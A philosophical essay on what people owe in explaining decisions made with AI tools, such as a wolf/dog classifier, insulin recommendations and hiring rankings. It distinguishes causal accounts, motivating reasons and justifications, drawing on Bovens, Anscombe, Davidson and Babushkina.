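# Accountability for actions taken with AI tools, and what a morally satisfactory explanation requires

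## Accountability, reasons and a worked example

A person is accountable when she owes others an explanation and a justification of her conduct and may face consequences for it. A surgeon is accountable to her patients and to a disciplinary tribunal, a minister to parliament, and a parent to the rest of the family. Many decisions that people must account for now involve an AI tool, a system whose output a person uses in deciding what to do. For example, a doctor may receive a likely diagnosis, or a personnel manager a ranked list of applicants. If somebody asks why the doctor chose a particular treatment, part of the truthful answer is that the system's output supported it, but it is unclear how far that answers the question.

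In *AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina (2025) argues that to account for an action in a morally satisfactory way, a person has to give her reasons for it. Reconstructing the chain of events that led to the action is not enough. Babushkina adds that a person can give such an account only if she evaluated those reasons while still deciding, by checking whether the things she relied on were true and whether they supported the action. The second claim is more contentious, because it makes the quality of an explanation depend on what the person did before anyone asked for it. Judging either claim requires care with the words "accountable" and "reason", which philosophers, lawyers and political scientists use differently.

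### A relation between two parties

Several researchers in AI ethics take their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens, a professor of public administration, wanted the word to be more than a general term of praise for good government. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his conduct to the forum, which can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist.

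Each clause rules something out. An agency that puts its files online is transparent, but it has not yet accounted to anyone. A press officer who reads out a statement and leaves has given an explanation without taking questions. The clause about consequences is the disputed one, since some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens keeps it because he thinks the possibility of sanctions, even if none follow, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot formally punish anyone may still get a wrong put right, and because forums sometimes approve of what they hear and reward it. The consequence can be as slight as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

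Bovens wrote about officials, but his definition also applies fairly easily to private life. The obligation can be informal, and in an earlier chapter Bovens (2005) allowed that the forum might be God, for a devout Christian, or a person's own conscience. Conscience is a rather weak forum because the actor both asks and answers the questions, but it covers cases where a private person makes a bad decision that nobody else hears about.

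Bovens insists that the account comes after the act, and he separates accountability from consultation and other influences on a decision before it is made. He also observes that people who expect judgement tend to adjust their conduct in advance. This point about incentives is much weaker than Babushkina's. An official might prepare carefully because he fears the questions, but it would not follow that an official who prepared badly has no good answer.

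### Explaining and being held responsible

This definition includes two features that usually occur together but can occur separately. In *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) call them "explanation" and "held responsible". By the second, they mean that the forum responds to the actor by blaming him, praising him or demanding an apology or, if the forum is a court, by punishing him or ordering him to pay.

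Porter and colleagues use a legal example in which one person owes an explanation and another faces the consequences. Suppose an employee was directly involved in somebody's injury, but the legal duty towards the victim lay with his employer. The employee owes an explanation, and may well have to give evidence in court about what he did and saw. The employer, who may have been nowhere near, faces liability for breach of the duty. Porter and colleagues expect this pattern to be common with AI, with more people owing explanations than facing consequences. They also see a danger in it, because companies can explain at length in ways that never expose them to any response.

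The machine has neither role in their scheme. They argue that it cannot explain, and that "accountable AI" is shorthand for techniques that help people explain what a system does.

### Causes, liability and character

Causal responsibility requires less than either of these. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if her conduct was among its causes, just as a storm can be causally responsible for a fallen tree. Porter and colleagues think that moral accountability in the "held responsible" sense requires some causal connection to the outcome, but that most of the scrutiny falls on the reasons the person believed favoured her conduct. They imagine engineers who diligently build automatic emergency braking into a car, for good reasons that the people affected could not reasonably reject. In rare cases the braking injures someone. The engineers helped to cause the injury, but it would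 still be unfair to blame them.

Someone can also take the blame for something they did not do. In many public organisations, the minister or director takes full responsibility towards the outside world for what subordinates did, while the subordinates answer internally to their superiors. Bovens notes that this arrangement often meets moral objections when punishment is at stake, and that judging each official by his own contribution is morally better. So political accountability can fall on someone who did not cause the action, but people start to object when moral accountability does too.

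Legal liability comes apart from reasons altogether in one class of cases. Under strict liability a defendant is liable regardless of fault, and Porter and colleagues give the example of an employer who must pay for the civil wrongs of an employee. The court needs to establish that the defendant stood in the right relation to the harm. She does not have to show that she behaved as she ought to have done. Part of the rationale is practical, since the rule helps to ensure that victims receive compensation. A person can therefore have an impeccable account of her conduct and lose the case. (Whether morality contains anything similar becomes a live question with AI agents, which carry out many steps for a person without her deciding each one.)

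In the philosophy of moral responsibility, Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). An action is attributable to someone when it expresses what she values and so reveals something about her as a person. Accountability, for Watson, also involves other people, who may make demands of her and respond with blame or sanctions if she fails to meet them. David Shoemaker, in work from 2011 and 2015, added answerability to these two and tied each of the three to a different emotional response.

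Suppose a manager humiliates a trainee in a meeting. If the act shows a cruel streak, it is attributable to him, and his colleagues may fittingly feel disdain. He is answerable in so far as they can ask what reasons he saw for doing it, and if he comes to see that his judgement was poor, regret is the fitting response. He is accountable, in Shoemaker's sense, because he showed too little regard for the trainee, who may fittingly be angry.

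Shoemaker, Bovens and Babushkina use these terms differently. Shoemaker treats answerability and accountability as separate types of responsibility. Bovens connects answerability with the stage of accountability at which the forum asks its questions. Babushkina describes the accountability requirement as an obligation to explain one's actions, without including consequences. From here on, "accountability" has the broad meaning it had in the opening sentence, which covers explanation, justification and possible consequences. "Answerability" means the part of accountability that consists of being open to a demand for one's reasons, whether or not one is to blame.

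### Three kinds of reason

A demand for someone's reasons is ambiguous unless it is clear which kind the questioner wants. Maria Alvarez distinguishes three kinds in *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017 edition).

Her example of a person who vacuums the house early in the morning, slightly adapted, shows all of them at once. A guest with a dust allergy is arriving at noon. That fact is a normative reason (some authors, including Babushkina, say "justificatory") because it counts in favour of vacuuming, whether or not the person vacuuming has thought about it. She has forgotten about the allergy, and vacuums at seven because the noise will annoy the inconsiderate man next door. That is her motivating reason, the consideration that she took to favour the action and for which she acted. She is also in a bad temper after a sleepless night, and may not know it. Her bad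 temper is an explanatory reason because it helps to explain why she acted, but she did not take it to favour vacuuming.

A normative reason can be outweighed. If the walls are thin and her neighbour is asleep, that is a reason not to vacuum at seven, and whether she ought to vacuum depends on which reason is stronger.

A single fact often plays more than one of these roles. Alvarez (2008) imagines eating more spinach because she needs iron. Her need for iron is both a reason in favour of eating spinach and the reason she acts on. Accountability is harder when these reasons differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes motive from justification with the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. There is good reason for the tax because it will reduce child obesity, but some members of the government are motivated by their shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.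 If a parliament asked those ministers for their reason and they cited obesity, it would learn why the tax is a good idea but not why they voted for it.

The kinds of reason can also differ when someone acts on a false belief. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful, but she has not. Her supposed infidelity is the reason he acts on, but it cannot justify anything because it never happened. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing.

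Not everyone agrees that only facts can be normative reasons. Suppose a man orders a gin and tonic and is given a glass of petrol. On one view, he has no reason to drink it. On the rival view, called perspectivism, his reasonable belief that the glass holds gin gives him one. The first view fits better with the definition above, on which a normative reason is a fact, and it still allows us to treat the man fairly if he drinks. He cannot offer a justification, which would show that he did the right thing, but he may have an excuse, which would let him admit the mistake and argue that he should not be blamed for it.

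The difference between the kinds of reason matters for reading the literature on AI, where writers switch between them. Porter and colleagues define a "normative explanation" as one that gives the reasons why an action is right or good. A few paragraphs later, they describe the normative explanations that moral scrutiny looks for as the reasons that the actors *took* to favour their conduct. The first are normative reasons and the second are motivating ones. The distinction makes no difference for the spinach-eater, but it is crucial for the ministers with shares. Babushkina groups motivating and explanatory reasons together, and describes a justificatory reason as one that cites a norm sanctioning the action, where Alvarez would cite a fact. She wants an account to show how the things that led the agent to think her action right relate to what would in fact make it right.

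### The animal in the photograph

Babushkina develops all of this through one invented case. Someone has to decide what to do with an animal that she cannot see, even in a picture. If it is a dog, she will take it home to her family as a pet. An AI system with the brand name "Best Classification System Ever" receives a photograph and outputs that the animal is, to some percentage, a dog. She has no other information and does not know how the system arrived at the figure.

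She also does not know that the system has a flaw. It is a deep neural network, a program that extracts statistical patterns from sample images, and it is meant to distinguish wolves from dogs that look like wolves. It has a reported "high success rate". But every wolf in the sample images stood in front of snow, and the system classifies an image as "wolf" based on the snow in the background. The success rate holds for images composed in the same way but may be worthless for others. The system could classify a wolf photographed on a summer lawn as very probably a dog.

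Her rule is to adopt the animal only if it is not wild. Given that rule, the normative reason for adopting it is that it is a dog, if it is one. Her motivating reason is the same consideration as she sees it, that it is a dog and so can come home. The explanatory reasons include the fact that she believes it is a dog and, perhaps, that she badly wants to please her child. The classifier's output is in the first place her ground for believing that the animal is a dog, rather than any of these reasons, and it bears on the adoption only through that belief. When her family asks why she adopted it and she answers "I thought it was a dog", they can then ask why she thought so, and any answer she gives has to rely on the output.

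Suppose the animal is a wolf and it bites the child. The adopter is causally responsible, together with the people who assembled the sample images and the company that sold the system. She may also be liable, whatever her reasons were. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, with some exceptions, even if the keeper was not careless. She also owes her family an account of why she adopted it. She cannot justify the adoption, because what would have justified it is not true. At best she has an excuse, and its strength depends on how innocent her ignorance was, including whether she ought to have found out more about the system before trusting it.

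Now suppose that the animal is a dog. Nobody gets hurt, and probably nobody asks her to explain the adoption. There was a normative reason for it, and she acted on that reason. But her deliberation was exactly the same as in the first version, and she was no better able to say why she trusted the output.

The case is artificial. Anyone adopting a pet would go and look at it, and a radiologist who uses a classifier has usually seen the X-ray and can cite what she saw. Babushkina removes every other source of information so that the account depends entirely on the output. The case alone therefore cannot settle how far her conclusions apply to people who have other information.

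## Explaining an action by its causes and by the agent's reasons

Suppose the adopter's family asks why she brought the animal home, and she answers with a complete and accurate record of what happened. Someone took a photograph and uploaded it. The network converted it into a percentage, the percentage appeared on a screen, light from the screen reached her eyes, signals travelled through her brain and down her arm, and her hand signed the adoption form. Her family could reasonably ask the question again, because the record fits equally well whether she wanted a pet or thought she was signing for a parcel.

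Adding more causal links would not help. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review that draws on more than 250 publications, reports that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and they usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The family wants to know why she adopted the animal rather than leaving it where it was. The record does not contain the kind of fact that would explain this, and philosophers have disagreed for about seventy years over what kind of fact that is.

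### What "why?" asks for

The modern discussion starts with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social". It suits the topic of accountability rather well because it starts from a question people ask each other, while most theories start from a state inside the agent.

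A person can refuse the question. If she says "I didn't know I was doing that", or if the movement was a spasm of the kind people have while dropping off to sleep, there is no reason for her to give. But one action has many descriptions, and she may know what she is doing under some of them and not others. Imagine a recruiter who accepts a ranking and thereby rejects every applicant over 55. She knows that she is accepting the ranking. If someone asks why she is rejecting the older applicants, she can truthfully say that she had no idea she was. (Whether she ought to have known is a separate matter, and probably the one her employer will care about.)

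A person who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts that the question "Why?" applies, but reports that she has no reason to offer. This is a good answer from somebody doodling on an envelope. Anscombe observes that elsewhere it may make no sense, meaning that we cannot understand the person who says it. One example would be an official who stopped a family's housing benefit and said she had no particular reason.

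Anscombe herself raises a difficulty for the definition. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "why?" about something a person did, but being startled is not a reason for knocking over a cup. She calls it a mental cause, meaning something that produced the movement and that the person can report without having to observe herself. So we can't tell from the word "because" whether a speaker is giving a reason, even when she is talking sincerely about her own mind.

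### Laws or the point of the action

Philosophers of history were having a parallel argument in the same years. In 1942 Carl Hempel had claimed that explanation in history has the same form as explanation in physics. When a car radiator cracks on a cold night, we explain it by citing the conditions (it was full of water and the temperature fell below freezing) and the general laws about water and metal that imply it would crack. William Dray replied that this "covering-law model" suits individual human actions particularly badly. A historian who wants to understand why a general retreated tries to see the situation as the general did and work out why retreating made sense. Hempel accepted that historians imagine themselves in another person's place, but he thought this was only a way of coming up with hypotheses.

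A discussion note, *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966), prints the two patterns of explanation together. Hempel's runs:

- A was in a situation of kind C.
- A was a rational agent at the time.
- Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x.
- Therefore, A did x.

Dray's is shorter:

- A was in a situation of kind C.
- In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x.
- Therefore, A did x.

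Hempel's third line is a prediction about what people will do, while Dray's second line is a judgement about what is worth doing. Suppose a tribunal asks a doctor why she prescribed a drug, and she replies that competent doctors who see this message on this screen usually prescribe it. That may be true and well documented, but she has described what doctors generally do without giving any reason in favour of the drug. Miller similarly found in the research on everyday explanation that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless somebody also explains why it holds.

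Hempel pointed out that Dray's pattern has a serious gap too. The fact that x was the thing to do does not show that A did it, since people often fail to do the thing to do. The pattern also fits someone who did x for a different reason, like the ministers with shares who voted for a good tax.

Hempel tried to close the gap by adding that A was rational, but this does not work very well. In an essay from 1976, Donald Davidson imagines Ada pressing the buttons 7, 2, 9 and cube root on her calculator because she wants the cube root of 729. This explains her action very well. But people have reasons for a great many things they never do, and Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, guesses that the proportion they act on is "vanishingly small". If the explanation worked by showing that her action was to be expected, it would be a terrible one. Adding that she was rational does not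 help, because irrational people also act for reasons. The law could instead say that anyone who is rational with respect to a particular belief and desire will act on them, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a 2021 essay on Dray, describes Hempel's covering-law model as apparently defeated, largely thanks to critics like Dray. Hempel never offered the model as an account of everything people call explaining, or of the explanation a doctor owes a tribunal. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* he sets aside, for example, explaining the rules of a contest or how to bake a Sachertorte.

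### Having a reason and acting for it

When Davidson published his best-known paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", in 1963, most of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, he was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, and philosophers now often treat the view that reasons are causes as obvious.

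Davidson begins with a claim his opponents could accept, that a reason explains an action only if it leads us to see what the agent saw, or thought he saw, in the action. Saying that the action appealed to him is not enough, because we need to know what about it appealed. Davidson analyses such a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, which can be a lifelong principle or a passing whim, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The adopter wanted to give her family a dog, and she believed that adopting this animal would do that. He calls explanations of this type "rationalizations", without implying that they are insincere. Here the word keeps its more common meaning of reasons that somebody offers afterwards but did not act on.

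A desire and a related belief explain an action only under certain descriptions. For example, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. Davidson counts flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the prowler as one action. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

A person can have the attitude and the belief, and do the thing, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, thinks exercise will help, and exercises. He might still go to the gym only to see a friend who works there. To say that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight is a further claim, and a theory of reasons has to explain what it adds.

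Davidson's opponents replied that giving a reason redescribes the action and fits it into a familiar pattern. For example, a driver raised his arm, and we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agrees that we learn this, but denies that it shows how the reason explains the action. The driver was approaching a turn, knew that he ought to signal, knew how to do it, and raised his arm. All of that could also be true of a driver who was waving to his sister. The pattern explains why the driver raised his arm only if it includes the fact that he raised it in order to signal, and including that fact assumes the relation between reason and action that needed explaining.

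Davidson concludes that the difference is causal. The man exercises in order to lose weight if his desire to lose weight and his belief about exercise together cause him to exercise. Davidson does not claim to have proved this. He says that, without a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for such a view is that it alone promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. His argument is therefore a challenge to give a good non-causal account of "because".

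Two of the paper's answers to objections matter for accountability. The first is that you can know what caused an event without knowing a law that would have predicted it. If you see a rock hit a window, you can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing which blows break which windows. Davidson thinks that some law must cover the case, but it may be a law of physics or chemistry that does not mention rocks or windows. Similarly, a belief and a desire can cause an action even though no law predicts what people with that belief and desire will do. Davidson can therefore agree with Hempel that reason explanations are causal, and with Dray that they do not depend on knowing laws of human behaviour.

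The other objection, from A. I. Melden, was that if actions had causes, the agent would be a "helpless victim" of whatever happened in her. Davidson replies that this treats every cause as if it were another agent pushing the person around. Some of the causes are the person's own states, and when those states are her reasons, being caused by them makes the action free and intentional.

### The climber

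Davidson added a necessary qualification to this last claim ten years later. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and he lets go. The desire and belief that would have given him a reason to let go caused him to do so, but he did not let go for that reason or intentionally.

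Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson borrows a milder example from Daniel Bennett. A man tries to kill someone by shooting at him and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. One might exclude this case by requiring that the death come about roughly as the killer planned. That requirement does not help with the climber, because his chain goes wrong before he has done anything. One can say that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", but Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out that way. He still held that acting for a reason involves causation, but he gave up hope of defining it in causal terms.

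Wanting to be rid of a companion's weight could lead one climber to let go on purpose and make another lose his nerve and let go by accident. The moral difference is great, because the first climber has killed his companion. An account of what caused an event can therefore include the agent's beliefs and desires without giving her reasons.

People who deny that reasons are causes take the climber example as a sign that the causal theory starts from a mistaken assumption. In *Intention*, Anscombe says that a motive is not a cause at all. According to Richter's *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, she thinks the intention is a part or an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. On this view, there is no need to find the right kind of link between two separate events. The frightened climber had a wish and his hands slipped, but nothing he did can be described as letting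 go in order to save himself.

Anscombe's account also applies to the man at the gym. On her account, someone cannot do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it will have no such effect. If the man became convinced that exercise would not make him lose weight, but carried on going exactly as before, that would be good evidence that he was never going in order to lose weight. A follower of Davidson will say that this test works only because it detects which desire caused him to go, and it is not obvious how to settle the disagreement. Not much about accountability depends on settling it, because both sides distinguish having a reason from acting for it and agree that the frightened climber did not let go for a reason.

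### What a purely causal account leaves out

If Davidson is right, every explanation that gives the agent's reasons cites causes, so citing causes cannot be a fault in an explanation. Babushkina objects that a purely causal explanation places the explanation outside the agent's will. That objection is fair when the causes cited are the photograph, the screen and the nerve signals, but not when the cause is the adopter's own wish to give her family a dog. Babushkina probably does not mean it that broadly, since she wants an account of the internal states that "led to" the action, which itself sounds causal.

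The adopter's record is inadequate because someone could know every event in it and still not know what she thought counted in favor of taking the animal home. This also explains why the climber's account does not give his reasons, even though it mentions his desire. He did not let go in order to get anything.

The contrast between causes and reasons does not excuse anyone from getting the causes right. On Davidson's view, it is a causal matter which consideration moved the ministers who voted for the sugar tax, and they can lie or be mistaken about it. (How often people are mistaken about their own reasons is an empirical question.)

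Giving a reason for an action does not justify it in a strong sense. Davidson allows that every reason explanation shows that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view, but he calls this sense of justification "somewhat anaemic". Anscombe makes a similar point with the example of a man who gives as his reason that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. We then know what he saw in the action, and there is no further "what for?" to ask, but we can still attack his reasoning, and we can do so only because we know his reason.

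Hans-Johann Glock thinks the real conflict between Davidson and philosophers in Wittgenstein's tradition is about what a reason is. Davidson's official position is that reasons are mental states, while his opponents think they are what a person believes or desires, usually a fact or state of affairs in the world. The second view fits the way people normally explain their actions. The adopter would say "because it was a dog", not "because I was in a state of believing that it was a dog", and her family can go and inspect the animal.

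### "Because the AI recommended it"

A person who says "I did it because the AI recommended it" could mean at least three things.

The tool's output may have merely triggered the action, as when an alert flashes and a trader presses "sell" before reading it. This is close to the case of the startled man and his cup. It is true that the trader sold because the alert flashed, but this gives a mental cause of the sale, not his reason for it. He cannot defend the sale by citing the alert, since he did not take it to favour selling. At most he can explain how the sale happened, and perhaps how he got into the habit of pressing the button so quickly. A clerk who clicks "accept" four hundred times a day is harder to classify. If she knew what she was doing each time but had no particular reason, the question "why?" applies to her, and she has a very poor answer.

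The AI tool's output may instead have been evidence. Davidson mentions "The paper said it was going to snow" as an ordinary way of giving a reason, although strictly it gives only part of one. The newspaper report supports the belief that it will snow, and that belief and the wish to stay warm together give a reason for taking a coat. Anscombe distinguishes the "why?" that asks for evidence from the "why?" that asks for a reason for acting. In her example, a pupil who says "I am going to fail this exam" as a prediction can support it by mentioning the lessons she missed, but if she intends to fail, she has to say what is attractive about failing. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* equates evidence in this sense with reasons for belief.

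On this reading, the speaker has left out a step, and her questioner can ask what the output led her to believe and how that belief favoured what she did. The adopter can easily answer that the output led her to believe the animal was a dog. A personnel manager whose software recommends rejecting an applicant may find it harder to answer. If the recommendation indicates that the applicant lacks a required licence, the manager has a fact that she can state and check. If she cannot say what it indicates, she only has evidence that rejecting the applicant is somehow for the best. That evidence could still be worth something if she knows that the system's past recommendations turned out well. In either case, she has a reason that she can try to defend and others can dispute.

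Finally, the speaker may have obeyed the output as an instruction. Anscombe discusses "I put it down because he told me to", and says that in such cases the distinction between a mental cause and a reason is not sharp. A recruit who drops his bag at a shout is barely acting for a reason, but a nurse who follows a consultant's order usually is, because she can say why the consultant's orders deserve to be followed. The same difference can arise when someone does what an AI system tells her. "It told me to" is not much of a defence by itself. But if her hospital requires staff to follow the system's dosage unless they see a specific problem with it, she can cite that rule and defend it, for instance on the ground that it protects patients from individual error. She would then be relying on the authority of the hospital, which adopted the rule and can answer for it.

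Obeying an instruction also does not limit what a person has to account for. In Anscombe's *Intention*, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. Suppose he knows the water is poisoned and says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." Anscombe holds that, given this answer, the poisoning is not intentional. But he knew he was poisoning the people in the house, and hardly anyone would think his answer clears him. A benefits officer who knows that a system wrongly cuts off disabled claimants, and who says she was only processing its recommendations, is in much the same position.

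Anscombe's test for the man at the gym can help distinguish these readings. A questioner can ask the speaker what she would have done if she had learned beforehand that the output had no connection with the facts. She would have stopped relying on it if she was using it as evidence, but might well have carried on if she was obeying it. The question hardly applies to the trader who pressed "sell" in a fright, since he was not relying on anything. The speaker's answer will not be conclusive, because she may misjudge herself, but it gives her questioner something specific to pursue.

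### When causes excuse

Babushkina says that causal accounts can still be relevant when we need to show that someone is *not* accountable. P. F. Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) helps explain why by describing two ways of regarding a person. Normally we respond to other people with attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which involve expecting some goodwill from them. We can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see a person as someone to manage, treat or guard against. We may then pity or fear that person, but we do not resent her or really argue with her about her reasons.

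Excuses such as "he was out of his mind" and "he's only a child" invite the objective attitude, since they suggest that we should not hold the person to the usual expectations, at least for now. Someone who says "he was pushed" or "he didn't know" denies only that the injury showed any ill will on his part, and still regards him as an ordinary responsible adult.

Compulsion can mean two different things. If someone grabs a pharmacist's hand and forces it onto the "dispense" button, the question "why did you dispense it?" does not apply to her, and a causal account is a complete explanation. If someone points a gun at her and tells her to press the button, she has a very good reason to do so, because she wants to stay alive. She can fully explain her action by giving that reason, and most people would accept the explanation.

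Cases of deception usually require both kinds of account. Suppose the company that sold the adopter her classifier had forged its test results. She would explain that she adopted the animal because she believed it was a dog, and that she believed this because of the classifier's output and the published results. The forgery then explains how she came to have a false belief through no fault of her own. Babushkina seems right to add that even if other people deliberately hid crucial information from the adopter, she would still have to show that she had sufficient grounds to trust them, unless she was forced to act.

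When an agent was incapacitated, a causal explanation of her action replaces one that gives her reasons. This can excuse her, but it also gives others grounds not to rely on her judgement. A doctor whose blood sugar had collapsed may truthfully say that she was in no state to weigh anything when she approved the system's recommendation. Her colleagues would probably stop being angry with her, but they would also be right to keep her away from patients and not to ask for her judgement until she had recovered. Somebody who was well and says "the interface made me do it" is asking for the same leniency, presumably without wanting to be treated as a person whose judgement does not count.

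We can take the objective attitude towards capable adults for a limited purpose, and Strawson thought we sometimes do so as a matter of policy. A hospital investigating a medication error may want to know how the screen's layout and the length of the shift led a nurse to accept a bad recommendation. It can redesign the screen without deciding whether she was at fault. If nearly everyone accepts recommendations on that screen, this may be a reason to judge her less harshly, but the hospital still has to ask her for her own reasons.

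Another causal excuse is that the outcome would have happened anyway. For example, an officer might reject a claim at four in the afternoon on the advice of a system that automatically rejects any claim nobody has dealt with by midnight. The claimant would have lost the money either way. But Davidson points out that even when something would have happened regardless, it can still depend on a person whether she does it intentionally. The officer still rejected the claim for reasons of her own, and the claimant can ask her for them.

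Babushkina thinks that ordinary use of AI provides none of these kinds of excuse. She writes that AI is "not the same as a gun at the head or a hurricane", because the user remains free and can get the relevant information. She may be optimistic about the information, since many users have no practical way of finding out how a system was built or tested. But if a user could have found out and did not bother, Babushkina thinks the user may even be to blame for getting into that position.

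## What makes an explanation morally satisfactory

Suppose the adopter has no excuse of this kind, because nobody forced or deceived her and she was well when she signed the form. Her family still wants to know why she brought the animal home, and she could give several truthful answers. Babushkina works out which answer would be good enough mainly by ruling out those that would not.

### Answers that fall short

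The record of the photograph, the screen and the signature fails because it leaves out what the adopter took to favour the adoption.

She could say instead that she wanted to make her child happy. This is a reason she acted on, and it helps her family understand her. Babushkina calls such reasons "sense-giving" because they form a personal story about why the action meant something to the agent. Babushkina objects that the story need not show how the agent's state of mind was related to the rightness of what she did. The adopter would have wanted to please her child just as much if the animal had been a wolf, so her family cannot tell from this answer whether she did anything to avoid bringing one home.

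This dismissal seems a little hasty. The fact that an adoption would please a child counts in favour of it, so it is a normative reason too, although the danger from a wolf would easily outweigh it. Personal motives can also change our opinion of someone. If one adopter wanted to please her child and another wanted to frighten the neighbours, we would judge them differently even if they had relied on the same output. The wish to please a child may even explain a mistake, for example if the adopter had already promised her child a puppy and so read the percentage generously. The wish is therefore part of a full account of the adoption, but it can't be all of it.

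She could also cite her rule that people should not adopt wild animals. The rule is meant to apply to anyone in her position, unlike her personal wish to please a particular child. If the animal is a dog, the rule shows why adopting it was acceptable. But it does not explain her motive or how she concluded that this animal was not wild.

Babushkina concludes that we should ask the adopter "What grounds did you have to believe that it was right" to adopt the animal. A good answer has to connect the adopter's beliefs, and her grounds for them, with the normative reasons that would make the adoption right. She might say, "We should only take in an animal that isn't wild. I believed this one was a dog because the system classified it as one, and I had the following reasons to rely on the system."

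"I thought it was a dog" is only part of that answer. Babushkina shows what is missing by rewriting the adopter's rule twice:

- If it is a dog, I adopt it.
- If I am right that it is a dog, I have a good reason to adopt it.
- If the output is a good reason to believe that it is a dog, I have a good reason to adopt it.

The adopter needs the second version because her belief may be false, and the third because the output is her only information. If the output is not a good reason for the belief, she does not know enough to decide either way. So her account has to include why the system deserved to be believed. It would not be enough to say how she came to trust it, since she might have trusted it because of a clever advertisement. (What would make a classifier worth trusting is a large subject of its own.)

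### The insulin prescription

Porter and colleagues reach a similar standard by comparing three kinds of account, using a case in which an AI system recommends insulin for a patient:

- A description reports a decision, action or outcome: the system recommended insulin.
- A causal explanation says what produced an effect: the insulin brought the patient's glucose level down.
- A normative explanation gives the reasons why a decision was right: simpler treatments had failed to control the disease, and insulin was likely to preserve the patient's life.

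They argue that accountability needs normative explanations in particular. Most legal cases, they say, require only a bare description, and liability often depends on a causal connection to the harm.

Their causal example explains why the patient's glucose fell after the prescription, but not why anyone prescribed insulin. Still, a patient who asks "why insulin?" may well want to hear that it lowers glucose, because that is part of what makes it a good treatment. Causal facts about a treatment can therefore be part of a normative explanation, but causal facts about the doctor, such as how the recommendation caught her eye, cannot.

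The normative explanation does not mention the doctor, and a colleague who had only read the patient's notes could give the same one. Suppose the doctor never looked at the earlier treatments. She saw the recommendation, was late for lunch, and clicked "prescribe". Everything in the normative explanation would still be true, but it would be misleading as an answer to "why did *you* prescribe it?" Babushkina's standard is more demanding here because it requires a link between the doctor and those reasons. The doctor must have believed, on some basis, that simpler treatments had failed, and must have prescribed insulin because of that belief.

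Some techniques show which inputs, such as the patient's age or weight, counted most towards a system's output. Porter and colleagues point out that this does not explain why insulin was the right treatment. They add that the people who developed or used the system have to give those reasons, and they worry that people will use the technical data to avoid being asked for them.

Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, a paper about governments' use of algorithms, gives the example of a system that rates a child as being at high risk because of a parent's postcode, shopping habits or employment history. Those facts may explain the prediction, and the parent might even be able to use them to get the resulting decision reversed. But they would not show the parent why the decision was appropriate. That requires somebody to defend it by reference to a moral, political or legal standard.

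### Complete accounts and successful ones

An explanation might be satisfactory because it truthfully tells the questioner everything she is entitled to know, or because it shows that the act was right. A wrongdoer's explanation can be satisfactory only in the first way.

A landlord who uses a tenant-screening tool might turn down a family. When they ask why, he says that the tool reported three children, that he can't stand noise, and that he knew the refusal was unfair but guessed they would not complain. His explanation seems complete. It does not justify the refusal, but it gives the family what they need to know to judge him. If he had refused to answer, or had invented a problem with their references, he would have wronged them a second time.

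A complete and truthful account must include the considerations the person acted on, even unflattering ones. It must also include her basis for believing them and anything she knew that counted against the act. The account must accurately describe her reasoning at the time, even if she was mistaken about the facts. For example, a person who adopted a wolf by mistake can truthfully say that she thought it was a dog.

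An explanation can be complete without including every detail. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency relative to an audience and a purpose, so the information has to be relevant and understandable to that audience and sufficient for their purpose. The same seems true of a personal account. An insurer may want to know which version of the classifier the adopter used, while the child with the bitten hand wants to know why the adopter let the animal into the house.

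A justification depends on facts beyond what the person believes. The adoption is justified only if the animal is a dog, the rule about wild animals is sound, and no stronger reason counts against adopting the animal. If any of these conditions fails, honesty does not make the adoption justified, so the adopter who brought home a wolf has at best an excuse.

It is not entirely clear which sense Babushkina means. She writes that the adopter has made the right choice only if the animal is in fact a dog, which seems to require justification. But she also says that the account should show what the agent was doing to comply with the normative reasons, and people can try to comply and fail. Her rewritten rule is unclear in the same way. On the second version, the adopter has a good reason only if she is right about the animal, while on the third she needs only good evidence, which occasionally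 points to the wrong animal.

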